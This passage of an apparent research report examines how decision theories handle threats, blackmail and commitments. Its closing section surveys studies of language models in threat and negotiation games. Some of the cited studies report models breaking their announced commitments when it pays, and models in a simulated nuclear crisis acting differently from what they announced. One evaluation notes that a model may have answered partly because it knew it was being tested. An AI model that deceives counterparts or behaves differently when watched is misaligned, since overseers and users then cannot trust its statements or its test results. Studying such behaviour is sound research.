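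Refusing can influence a maker only if the maker's decision depended on what targets like this one would do. Samin thinks it makes no difference whether the maker tried to predict the refusers in particular, but the numbers suggest that it can. Suppose a maker can't tell 1,000 targets apart and builds a machine to threaten them all if it expects to profit, which requires more than a third of them to yield. Some of the targets share a decision procedure, and the rest yield whatever happens:

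| Targets that share the procedure | If they all refuse | Loss to each if they refuse | Loss to each if they yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 40% still yield, so the maker builds the machine | 100 | 20 |
| 700 | 30% still yield, so the maker builds nothing | 0 | 20 |

An FDT agent that knew these figures would refuse if it were one of the 700 and yield if it were one of the 600. A causal reasoner facing the finished machine would yield in both cases. Considering the maker as well as the machine therefore helps a target only if enough others do the same.

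### Telling the kinds apart

A target that could recognise unconditional committers would yield to them and refuse everyone else, losing an average of 20u, where u is the share of threateners who are unconditional committers. At the break-even share of 20%, it would lose an average of 4, while a target that always yielded or always refused would lose 20.

Responsive threateners would then have a reason to pose as unconditional. A disguise, like any committed threat in the running example, is worth trying if it works more than a third of the time, so the target must see through at least two thirds of disguises to discourage them. Suppose it sees through 80%, but also mistakes a quarter of the genuine unconditional committers for fakes and refuses them. Nobody gains by faking, and at u = 20% the target loses 8 per rival on average.

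If the target sees through only half of the disguises, every responsive rival will try one. The target then pays 20 to each rival it fails to detect and suffers 100 from each one it detects and refuses, so its average loss rises to 56. A poor test is much worse than no test because it encourages threats, many of which the target then refuses.

Some evidence about whether a threatener is responsive is hard to fake. A demand that matches the target's bank balance suggests that the threatener studied the target first. A device built before the target existed probably didn't depend on a study of that target, although its maker may have had expectations about targets in general. A record of punishing people who were known to refuse is even stronger evidence that the threatener is unresponsive, because a responsive threatener would lose 10 with each punishment it carried out to fake that record.

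It can be equally hard to tell whether something is a threat. A reader of Samin's post warns that someone who ignores all threats will also ignore "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". The bank repossesses because it wants its money back, and a landlord evicts a non-paying tenant to let the flat to someone who will pay. In Schelling's terms, these are warnings. Samin accepts that they are not threats, provided nobody gave the bank or landlord these motives in order to pressure people.

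Contract law has a similar problem when one party threatens to break a contract unless the other accepts new terms. In the *University of Chicago Law Review*, the legal scholar Elhauge argues that the existing standards suggest a "contrived-threat test". In this report's terms, the question is whether the party would stop performing if it had nothing to gain from threatening to. A supplier whose costs have doubled might stop delivering in any case, while one that still profits at the old price would be giving up money only to put pressure on the buyer. The buyer may not know which kind of supplier it is dealing with, because it can't see the supplier's costs.

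*Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that giving in to extortion encourages others to extort, whereas a successful bargain doesn't encourage anyone to harm the parties. But many disputes involve both extortion and bargaining. One objection in *Iran and FDT*, a forum discussion of whether Iran behaves like an FDT agent, is that Iran's adversaries aren't simply blackmailers, because they have real interests in its nuclear programme and regional allies, and that internal constraints rather than a deliberate strategy lock Iran into its position. If that is right, neither side fits the model of a threatener who would have stayed away from a known refuser.

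Samin recommends that a target refuse when it knows nothing about the other side's payoffs. This is safe advice if most such demands come from responsive threateners. But a target that followed it literally would also refuse unresponsive threateners, and would suffer harm it could have avoided by yielding.

### What FDT recommends

FDT refuses a threat only when the threat depends on the target's decision procedure. Topper (2020) explains in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that FDT behaves just like CDT when the agent's own act is the only thing that depends on its procedure. If the threat would have arrived anyway, the only effect of refusing instead of yielding is to raise the loss from 20 to 100, so an FDT agent yields.

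If it can't tell what kind of threatener it faces, it compares 20 with 100u, using the u from before the threat arrived. This can make it yield even to a perfect predictor:

| Threatener | CDT | FDT | Blanket refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor, known to be one | Yields | Refuses | Refuses |
| Unconditional committer, known to be one | Yields | Yields | Refuses |
| Unknown, with 10% unconditional | Yields | Refuses | Refuses |
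| Unknown, with 30% unconditional | Yields | Yields | Refuses |

An agent that refuses every threat loses more than an FDT agent whenever the FDT agent can correctly identify an unconditional committer. If 5% of rivals are unconditional, the blanket refuser loses 5 per rival on average, while an FDT agent that never misjudged anyone would lose only 1. In exchange for the extra loss of 4, the refuser doesn't have to judge its rivals, rivals gain nothing by disguising themselves as unconditional, and nobody has to work out which events depend on the agent's decision procedure.

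### Topper's simulation

Whether a disposition to refuse would spread depends on how often it benefits the agents that have it. Topper studied a related question by simulating competition between FDT and CDT agents in an evolving population. The simulation used three games, none of which involves a threat. Topper discusses EDT but leaves it out of the simulation because of its problems and unpopularity.

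In each generation, the agents played 100 rounds. The program then copied 1% of them, with higher earners more likely to be copied, and removed 1%, with lower earners more likely to be removed. It also switched 0.1% to a random type.

The first game was a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 7 each, two defectors got 4 each, and a lone defector got 10 while its partner got 1. The population of 10,000 began with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, with the defectors standing in for CDT. Each agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time, and the FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. In the first generation, the expected payoff per game was 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators.

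FDT agents came to dominate the population. When signal accuracy was 60% or less, they always defected and spread no faster than the CDT agents, but at about 65% they eventually took over. They also took over when CDT agents initially outnumbered them about nine to one. But when Topper switched off mutation, the ratio stayed near nine to one, because the FDT agents met one another too rarely to gain from cooperating.

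The second game was transparent Newcomb's problem, with boxes worth 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. An FDT agent can expect 9,910 and a CDT agent 1,100, so FDT agents soon filled the population. With random payoffs and a random accuracy between 50% and 100%, FDT agents quickly took over in three of six runs. In the third game, each player tried to guess two thirds of the average guess. FDT agents settled at about 78% of the population and CDT agents at 22%.

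Much of this follows from the design. The FDT agents knew how accurate the signals were and correctly assumed that other FDT agents would act as they did. The CDT agents in the guessing game ignored one another when estimating the average, which Topper admits is a shallow way to model them. More importantly for threats, the predictor in the second game always responded to what the agent would do. The first game did include unresponsive players, and the FDT agents defected against them as a CDT agent would. But an FDT agent that mistook a defector for another FDT agent lost only 3. The simulation therefore supports FDT when others can predict what an agent will do and mistakes do little harm. It doesn't show how agents that refuse threats would fare against rivals who act the same way whatever the agent would do.

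A small extension of the running example suggests the starting point would matter there too. Suppose threateners can either commit blindly or inspect a target perfectly, which lowers their payoff by 3, and threaten only those that will yield. Threateners who commit blindly lose 10 on every target that refuses, so inspection is better only if more than 30% of targets refuse.

If 20% of targets refuse, threateners don't check whether a target will refuse before threatening it. Each refuser then loses 100 per encounter and each yielder loses 20, so refusers die out. If 50% refuse, threateners do check, so refusers lose nothing while yielders still lose 20, and refusers spread. Once fewer than 15% of targets yield, checking is no longer worthwhile and the threats stop. This assumes that threateners adjust faster than targets do.

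Both outcomes are stable. A commenter on Samin's post raises the same objection as DiGiovanni, that threateners have as much reason as targets to refuse to adjust. The commenter suggests that targets might gain an advantage by cooperating with one another, but expects that other factors could favour the threateners. In this example, cooperating would mean that more than 30% of targets refuse at once.

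## Is yielding a fault of causal reasoning or of the situation?

When most threateners are responsive and judge their targets well, agents that refuse lose less than agents that yield. Many philosophers accept this and still think the target of a committed threat is right to yield. In their view, refusers do better because they face better situations, so their smaller losses are not evidence that they reason better.

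Allan Gibbard and William Harper defended CDT in 1978 by arguing that if a good predictor in Newcomb's problem richly rewards people whom it expects to act irrationally, then irrational people will get rich, and two-boxers need not conclude that they chose badly. David Lewis added in 1981 that people who take both boxes never had the option of a million. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) mentions James Joyce's influential reply that CDT makes the best of the situation, given that the money is already either in the box or not.

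The same defence covers threats. A target that has received a committed threat can yield and lose 20 or refuse and lose 100. A known refuser loses nothing, but only because nobody threatened it, and the target can't choose to be in that position. Similarly, a card player who loses 20 on a terrible hand may have played better than someone who broke even on a good one.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can reward a bad rule. Suppose a predictor rewards agents that always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet and punishes everyone else. Those agents prosper, but their rule is still bad. Yudkowsky and Soares call such problems unfair because the payoff depends on how an agent decides. Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will choose, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. A problem with a responsive threatener is also fair, since the threatener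 leaves refusers alone whether they refuse out of pride or because they follow FDT.

Defenders of CDT therefore need a separate reason for calling refusal irrational. They usually appeal to dominance, arguing that in Newcomb's problem taking both boxes yields 1,000 dollars more whatever is in the opaque box. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any such comparison holds something fixed, and that the theories differ on what that should be. CDT holds the prediction fixed while varying the act, whereas FDT holds fixed the link between the two, so that taking one box yields more. The dominance argument therefore assumes CDT's choice of what to hold fixed, which is the point in dispute.

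Defenders of CDT also compare taking one box to giving up smoking in the smoking lesion problem, where quitting is plainly pointless. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a CDT agent would eagerly sign an early contract to take one box but would never sign one to give up smoking. The two cases therefore differ by CDT's own standards.

### Acts, dispositions and designs

The contracts show that a causal reasoner values being disposed to take one box or to refuse threats, but not that refusing is right once a threat has arrived. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares conflate such questions. He uses chess as an analogy. Checkmate determines who wins, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play worse than one who used rules of thumb, such as preferring rooks to bishops. In the same way, the test of a right act may differ from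 the procedure an agent should follow.

With the stakes of the running example, the answer depends on what we are judging:

| What we judge | Circumstances | Loss from yielding | Loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An act | A committed threat has arrived | 20 | 100 |
| A disposition | A responsive threatener with 90% accuracy has yet to decide | 18 | 10 |
| A design | 40% of future rivals will be unconditional committers, and the rest responsive with 90% accuracy | 18.8 | 46 |

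If a designer expected only 5% of rivals to be unconditional, refusing would lose 14.5 and yielding would lose 18.1, so the designer would choose to refuse. A disposition that works well against one kind of rival can therefore be a bad one to build into a system that will meet many kinds.

The defence that the target has only bad options concerns the act of yielding, while the observation that refusers do better concerns dispositions. The argument that Yudkowsky and Soares consider their best also concerns dispositions. They argue that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. They find it strange to imagine parents hiding decision theory textbooks to keep their children from learning the correct theory and suffering for it.

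MacAskill replies that what a parent should hope for depends on the world and on what the parent knows. If he knew what a long-dead predictor had put in the boxes and his daughter did not, he would want her to follow CDT and take both. Likewise, a parent who learns that a blackmailer's letter is already in the post will hope the child pays.

His own proposal, which he calls global CDT, is to judge everything by its effects, including acts and dispositions. It can then be right to be someone who refuses blackmail and wrong to refuse it when the letter comes. These verdicts don't contradict each other, because one is about a disposition and the other is about an act. But an agent that accepts this view and has the recommended disposition will sometimes do what it believes to be a mistake, as Parfit's threat-ignorer does.

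In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests that a designer could avoid this split by changing what the agent wants and leaving its decision rule alone. Suppose a blackmail victim is so proud that he would rather take the blackmailer down with him than submit. Refusing is then his best act under CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this about him stays away. In the running example, the target's pride would have to make paying feel worse by more than 80. Schwarz would build a causal reasoner that cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. The drawback is that an agent with enough pride to deter blackmailers will also refuse an unconditional committer and suffer the punishment.

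### Why Gauthier would keep a promise but not carry out a threat

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) tries to show that an act can itself be rational because it belongs to a beneficial plan. He starts with two farmers whose crops will be ready a week apart. Each would gain if they harvested together. The farmer whose crops are ready first is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. Once he has had help, he would only lose by returning it. The neighbour knows this and won't help, so both harvest alone.

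Suppose harvesting alone is worth 5 to the first farmer, mutual help 8, and getting help without returning it 10. He would gain by assuring his neighbour that he will return her help, but she is a good judge of sincerity, and he can't sincerely promise something he expects to have good reason not to do. If he always chooses whatever will be best from that moment on, she won't help him and he ends up with 5.

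One response is that he should make himself irrational, as Parfit's islanders do. Gauthier finds this unsatisfactory, because a way of reasoning is self-defeating if an agent must escape it to achieve his aims. He proposes to judge ways of deliberating by all their effects, including the acts they make possible and the acts they select. An act is then rational if a rational way of deliberating would select it. A farmer whose reasoning lets him give and keep assurances gets 8, so it is rational for him to return the help, even though he could get 10 by not returning it.

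This can't mean that every commitment is binding. Someone who promises to meet a friend whatever happens, having forgotten a crucial job interview, should break the promise. On Gauthier's view, the agent therefore compares how its life will go if it honours the commitment with how it would have gone if it had made none. If honouring the commitment is at least as good, the agent honours it. Otherwise it does whatever is now best. A buyer who offers 100 dollars for something the seller would have sold for 50 must still pay the 100 if the thing is worth that much to the buyer, because making no offer would have been no better.

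Gauthier applies the test to a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A rich scholar will pay you a million dollars at midnight if you sincerely intend, at that moment, to drink a toxin in the morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. Kavka thinks that drinking can't be rational, and that a rational person therefore can't form the intention. Gauthier would drink, because getting a million dollars and being ill for a day is better than avoiding the illness and getting no money.

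Threats fail the same test. Gauthier imagines two farmers who maintain a shared lane. One threatens to stop if the other does. If the other stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the first farmer without a usable lane. Had he made no threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers to having no usable lane. In the running example, a threatener that punishes a refusal ends up with −10 instead of the 0 it would have had without the threat. So it shouldn't punish, and if it knows this beforehand, it can't sincerely threaten either.

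An agent has to honour an assurance only after it has worked, since the neighbour has already helped, but has to carry out a threat only after it has failed. Gauthier had earlier defended nuclear deterrence by arguing that if it was rational to make a threat, it is rational to carry it out. He withdraws that view here because the failure of the threat is new information. However good the odds were, the threatener now knows that making the threat left it worse off.

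The change can rule out agreements from which both farmers would expect to gain. Suppose mutual help is worth 8 to the first farmer with probability 80% and nothing otherwise, and he will find out which only after his neighbour has helped. An unconditional assurance is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to him, more than the 5 from harvesting alone. But in the unlucky case, honouring it would leave him with 0, worse than if he had never given it, so he can't sincerely offer it. He could promise to help only if things turn out well. The neighbour would then get 10 with probability 80% and 0 otherwise, an average of 8, which is less than the 9 she gets by harvesting alone, so she declines.

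Gauthier judges a commitment as part of a policy. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutters may lose by retaliating today, but it should compare its position with what it would have been without the policy. Suppose a threatener in the running example makes ten threats, of which nine succeed. It gains 180 from those nine and loses 10 by punishing the one refuser. The total of 170 is better than the 0 it would have had without the policy, so by this test punishing is rational. The policy can't include what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would lose the threatener more if carried out than the whole policy could gain. If the threatener would lose 500 by punishing, it wouldn't do it, and couldn't sincerely threaten it.

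Gauthier mentions only briefly that a policy of resisting threats may be a rational response to a threatener, and that threats might disappear among fully rational people. His test gives a similar answer for the target. If a target has resolved to refuse a single threat and receives it anyway, it would lose 100 by refusing. Without the resolution it would have lost 20, so it should yield. But if it faces ten rivals and its policy of refusal deters nine, it loses 100 to the tenth, compared with 200 if it had yielded to all ten, so refusing is rational. If the tenth rival could inflict a loss of 1,000, the target should yield. Gauthier's position therefore lies between CDT and unconditional refusal.

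MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, doubts that this position is stable. Once the neighbour has helped, the farmer benefits most from going back to considering only the future. If he should deliberate in whatever way serves him best, he should now switch and withhold his own help. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help. Gauthier suggested in correspondence that an agent who drops its commitments like this never had the most beneficial way of deliberating. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks that no way of deliberating will be stable unless the agent's desires change, so that it comes to care about keeping promises or about punishing whoever ignores its threats.

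MacIntosh and Schwarz arrive at a similar remedy from different starting points. If they are right, a target that would benefit from refusing needs to acquire different aims before the threatener decides, but it can keep its theory of rational choice.

### Objections to refusing

Schwarz thinks the following case shows that FDT is insane. You have committed an indiscretion that will ruin you if it gets out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and you will never face a similar situation again. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because agents that refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz objects that you have already been blackmailed, so "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

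The case is less common than it sounds. If ruin is as bad as losing 1,000,000 dollars, the break-even error rate is one in a million, compared with one in a thousand in mechanical blackmail. If the blackmailer is very reliable but errs more often than one time in a million, both theories recommend paying the dollar.

Schwarz also disputes that FDT agents do better. Among agents that have already received a demand, those that follow CDT lose less. FDT agents may receive fewer demands over a lifetime, but someone could also set out to punish agents for following FDT. Schwarz adds a case in which FDT agents do badly even though nobody is punishing them. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he is sure would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather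 exist unhappily than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, and he has a worse life than a causal reasoner in his place.

MacAskill gives a more extreme version of the objection in a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The right one costs 100 dollars. The left one is free but contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. A long-dead predictor simulated you, predicted that you would take the right box, and therefore put the bomb in the left one. She errs only once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note explaining what she did. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't influence anyone else.

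FDT recommends the left box. Even if you value your life at 10 million dollars, a policy of taking the left box has an expected cost far below a cent, while a policy of taking the other box costs 100 dollars. But FDT violates a principle that MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy. The principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, is that an agent that is certain what each act will bring should choose the act that brings the most.

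In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski replied that the description of the problem leaves out the process that puts agents in front of the boxes. Demski thinks we should include that process and judge policies by the probabilities at its start. Wei Dai raised a difficulty for updateless theories. If the predictor's simulation of you also saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. But someone who cares only about the person having this experience would still take the right box, since a simulation loses nothing by doing so. Dai accepts that this is a problem for applying updateless theories to selfish humans, but thinks it matters less for AI systems, which needn't be selfish.

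MacAskill has another objection that applies directly to threats. A predictor may know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, without modelling anyone's reasoning. An FDT agent will then apparently treat the prediction as a correlation and take both boxes. Similarly, a blackmailer may target dentists because dentists usually pay, and an FDT dentist then has no more reason to refuse than a CDT dentist. MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign wherever ours doesn't. Whether it performs the same calculation depends on what the sign means to its users.

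The argument resumed on internet forums in 2026, when critics again objected that nobody can say what the world would be like if a mathematical function had a different output. One defender responded with a proposal that avoids the question. An agent starts with what CDT recommends, then uses ordinary evidence, such as tests or shared code, to look for processes in the world that match its own decision-making. It departs from CDT only if it expects to gain after allowing for the chance that the match is not real. In the running example, a target that is 85% sure, before any threat, that a rival accurately models it expects to lose 15 by refusing and 20 by yielding, so it refuses, whereas a target that is only 70% sure yields.

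The same defender compared Bomb to ransomware from attackers who leave alone companies known to refuse payment. The person facing the bomb is like a company that refuses to pay but was attacked because the attackers misjudged it. Critics judge refusal by this one branch of events, where it is disastrous, while defenders judge the policy across all branches. The defender doubts that appealing to the word "rational" can settle who is right.

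This describes the disagreement well and explains why examples have changed so few minds, since each side can accept the other's figures. But the choice between judging acts and judging policies isn't arbitrary in practice, because the situation determines whether someone is choosing an act, as when holding a blackmail letter, or a policy, as when writing a program for later use.

### Is causal reasoning responsible?

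EDT provides a test, because an EDT agent doesn't reason causally and yet pays in mechanical blackmail. Suppose a perfect predictor studies the target on Monday and decides whether to threaten it, and any letter arrives on Friday. We can ask what policy the target would prefer on different days:

| When the target judges | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction on Monday | Refuse | Refuse |
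| On Wednesday, before it knows whether a letter is coming | Yield | Refuse |
| On Friday, with the letter in hand | Yield | Yield |

Once the predictor has made its prediction, a causal reasoner no longer sees a reason to commit to refusing. An EDT agent would still sign a commitment on Wednesday, because signing is good evidence that no letter is coming, but by Friday that evidence is no longer useful.

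Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the same pattern in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Before it sees what the boxes contain, an EDT agent would pay to commit itself to taking one box, but once it sees the contents, it takes both. Causal reasoners lose their reason to commit when they can no longer causally affect the contents, and evidential reasoners lose theirs when their choice is no longer evidence about the contents.

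So causal reasoning doesn't explain why a target yields on Friday. CDT and EDT both recommend yielding because both let the agent act on what it has observed. To refuse on Friday, the agent must judge its policy from an earlier standpoint. An EDT agent only has to disregard the letter, but a causal reasoner must go back to before the prediction. Causal reasoning is at fault in retro blackmail, where the rival relies on the agent's original program, because no standpoint available to a causal reasoner is early enough.

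### Losing money without a threat

Oesterheld and Conitzer isolate this fault in a case with no threat and nothing to observe. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both know her predictions are right 75% of the time.

The box the buyer takes contains the 3 dollars only if the seller predicted wrongly, so it is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 dollars on average. The buyer therefore loses an average of 25 cents, while an EDT agent buys nothing.

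A causal reasoner treats the contents as independent of its choice. Let p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted it would take box 1 or box 2, and p₀ the probability that she predicted it would take neither. Box 1 is full unless she predicted box 1, and likewise for box 2, so

P(box 1 full) + P(box 2 full) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

The sum is at least 1, so at least one box is full with probability at least 1/2. That box seems worth at least $1.50, and the agent buys it for $1. Once it has paid, it takes its own choice into account and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

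The defence that worked for threats does not apply here because the buyer, unlike the target of a committed threat, could have walked away without losing anything.

The loss can even become certain. Suppose the seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't bind itself, and it expects to lose 25 cents on Tuesday, so it pays her. An agent that declined both offers would have kept its money. Choosing a whole plan on Monday would save the buyer the 20 cents, but it would still plan to buy a box, because the seller has already made her prediction. A causal reasoner makes the same mistake on Wednesday in the table above.

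The seller only has to predict slightly better than chance, which answers the objection defenders of CDT might make that nobody can predict people that well. If she is right 55% of the time, she can offer 2.10 dollars instead of 3. A box then seems to be worth at least 1.05 dollars but is really worth 0.45 × 2.10, or about 95 cents. Tossing a coin would protect the buyer, unless the seller can see the buyer using it and empties the boxes. Orthodox CDT also doesn't require an agent to randomise.

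Yudkowsky and Soares find a related failure in a story about Death, who perfectly predicts which of two cities a person will be in tomorrow and waits there. The person can pay 1 dollar for a truly random coin that would give them a 50% chance of escape. A causal reasoner declines because it treats Death's location as independent of its choice, so it acts as if it already had at least a 50% chance without the coin.

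Oesterheld and Conitzer consider one repair that would keep most of CDT. The buyer could give each box a range of probabilities and judge each purchase by the worst probability in the range. Since either box might be empty for all it knows, it buys neither, but it still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Against threats, the same caution would make matters worse. In the running example, an ordinary causal reasoner that puts the chance of punishment at 10% expects to lose only 10 by refusing, so it refuses to pay the 20. A cautious one that can't rule out a 30% chance judges refusal by a loss of 30, so it pays.

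## How do present AI systems respond to threats and ultimatums?

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when a rival threatens them or makes a final demand. In the crisis games described below, the models refused far more often than they gave way. But the threateners were free not to carry out their threats, and a causal reasoner also refuses a threat it thinks is unlikely to be carried out.

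### Threats in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action and separately chose an actual one, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement, and each side saw the other's announcement and action only afterwards.

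Threats seldom worked. The other side de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts as well as strikes, and after 18% of those at least as severe as a tactical nuclear strike. Eight of the available options were concessions of some kind, and no model ever chose one, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of choices.

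A target in this game had to guess whether its rival would do what it announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. Claude's matched 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it exceeded its announcements 70% of the time. The few threats that deterred a rival came from models that had already shown they would follow through.

The rules also penalized backing down. Territory shifted each turn toward the side that had acted more aggressively, and a large enough lead won the game. In the running example, a target that yields loses 20 and the interaction ends, but in this game it lost territory and could face another threat on the next turn. In some scenarios, a country that backed down might also lose its allies. A causal reasoner could easily have escalated under these rules, so the results aren't evidence for or against the view that the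 models follow CDT.

The same model could also behave very differently from one scenario to another. GPT-5.2's highest action per game had a median of 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one, on a scale where 1,000 means all-out nuclear war. It lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of the eight with deadlines. Payne suspects that OpenAI trained the model to avoid harmful answers and that this training restrained it until defeat looked certain, but can't confirm this from outside the company. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may explain part of the difference.

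### Ultimatums

Researchers usually test a language model as a responder by asking for the smallest offer it would accept. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) tells the model that another player will propose a split of 100 dollars and asks for that minimum. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar prompt and allows only whole-number answers.

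A causal reasoner that cares only about its own money should answer 1 dollar if the proposer won't see the answer before making an offer. If the proposer will see the answer and it is binding, the reasoner should answer 99. Neither prompt specifies which case applies. A model that answers 40 might care about fairness, or it might be setting a minimum that it expects the proposer to anticipate. The 2025 prompt also includes an example in which the responder accepts 40 dollars, which could bias answers toward 40.

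*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) instead induced an emotion in models, then asked them to accept or reject each of a range of unfair splits. Most models rejected more offers under induced sadness or disgust than when kept neutral. Earlier experiments had found the same in people. One explanation is that the models' training data includes descriptions of these effects, since the ultimatum game is so widely studied.

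If so, a model may reject an offer of 2 dollars out of 10 because people do, without working out what it would gain from a policy of rejecting. Even a real dislike of unfair offers would be compatible with CDT. The model also doesn't keep any money, so it gives up nothing by refusing.

### When AI agents can make commitments

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained agents that could bind themselves. The agents were simpler programs than language models, and they learned by trial and error to increase their own long-term rewards. At each step, every agent proposes its own action, sees all the proposals, and decides whether to commit to the combined plan. If all of them commit, they must carry it out, but if any agent declines, they all choose freely.

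This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, and the agents earned more than agents trained by several other methods. But an agent can't use such a device to make a threat, because the target can cancel the commitment by declining. In Chicken, this would be like a driver needing the other driver's permission to throw out the steering wheel. To test whether trained agents yield to threats, an experimenter would have to let one agent commit without the other's consent. Zhu and colleagues describe earlier theoretical work on such one-sided commitments.

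Experimenters have mostly studied how language models handle announcements that nobody enforces. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six games for ten rounds each. The models planned privately, announced an action and then acted. Some treated other players' announcements as binding commitments, while others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted to the end. When a model broke its word, it had usually planned to do so before the announcement. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another.

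*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) assigned the models' announcements itself to give every model the same opportunities to break them, and found that frontier models readily do so when it benefits them. A target that takes such announcements at face value will yield to bluffs, while one that dismisses them all may refuse a threat that its maker can't withdraw. The two targets may follow the same decision rule and differ only in their estimate of p, the probability of punishment.

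*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Chicken. Neither driver could commit, but the models received a score from 0 to 100% for how similar their opponent's decision-making was to their own. In Chicken, the score affected the models' choices mostly when it was low, possibly because a few models took a lack of similarity to mean that the opponent would do the opposite. With the payoffs used earlier, a driver who is sure of this should go straight, since that is worth 1 and swerving is worth −1. A driver who is sure that the other will make the same choice should swerve and get 0, because going straight would mean a crash.

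### Do models act as if their choices were linked?

The main game in that experiment was a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which directly tests whether a model treats a similar opponent's choice as independent of its own. A causal reasoner defects whatever the score. Suppose instead that a model treats a score of s as the probability that the opponent will copy its choice, and assumes the opponent will otherwise defect. If each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone cooperator gets 0, the model's expected payoff is 2s from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate when s exceeds 50%.

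Kundu and colleagues tested nine models, with ten samples for each similarity score. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models cooperated more as the score rose and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.

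GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100%. In its written reasoning, it tended to treat the opponent as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not influence. Its behaviour was the closest of the nine models' to what CDT recommends, but it might just have been repeating the textbook answer that defection is the dominant strategy. Nobody threatened it in the experiment, so we can't tell from the results whether it would pay a blackmailer.

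The other models did not apply a consistent alternative to CDT either. Some cooperated much less when told how different the players were instead of how similar, although the two descriptions convey the same information. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

### What models say about decision theory

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and others published a set of questions about problems like Newcomb's. Some test whether a model can work out what CDT or EDT recommends, and others ask what the model itself would do or which view it accepts. Models that did better on the first kind were more likely to favor EDT on the second. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern among newer Claude models. These models also agreed with EDT more often when given more computation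 for reasoning.

The questions do not measure agreement with FDT, but Mythos 5 often brought it up. In 102 answers, it worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. By Mythos 5's reading, FDT agreed with EDT in 90 of these cases and with CDT in the other 12. Mythos 5 gave FDT's answer in all of the 90 and in ten of the 12, so it agreed with FDT in 100 of the 102 cases and with CDT in ten. No expert checked whether it had interpreted FDT correctly.

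In one of the 12, the original version of XOR blackmail, Mythos 5 refused to pay. A CDT agent also refuses here, so this is no evidence that Mythos 5 would resist a committed threat. Mythos 5 also recognised the problem, named the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares and wrote that the expected answer was no. Anthropic notes that the model may have answered this way partly because it knew it was being evaluated.

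Some of the questions are also poor measures of what a model believes. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Claude model's system card, gives the example of whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer when it notices that her training method will make an agent behave more as CDT recommends. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times it was asked. This counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily give it too.

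Informal tests of Newcomb's problem point the same way as the question set. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported in June 2025 that the leading models would take one box. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* found the same for seven models in early 2026, then asked whether they would change their answer if the prize in the opaque box were 1,001 dollars instead of a million. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the expected payoffs in dollars are then:

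One box: 0.99 × 1,001 = 991

Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 2,001 = 1,010

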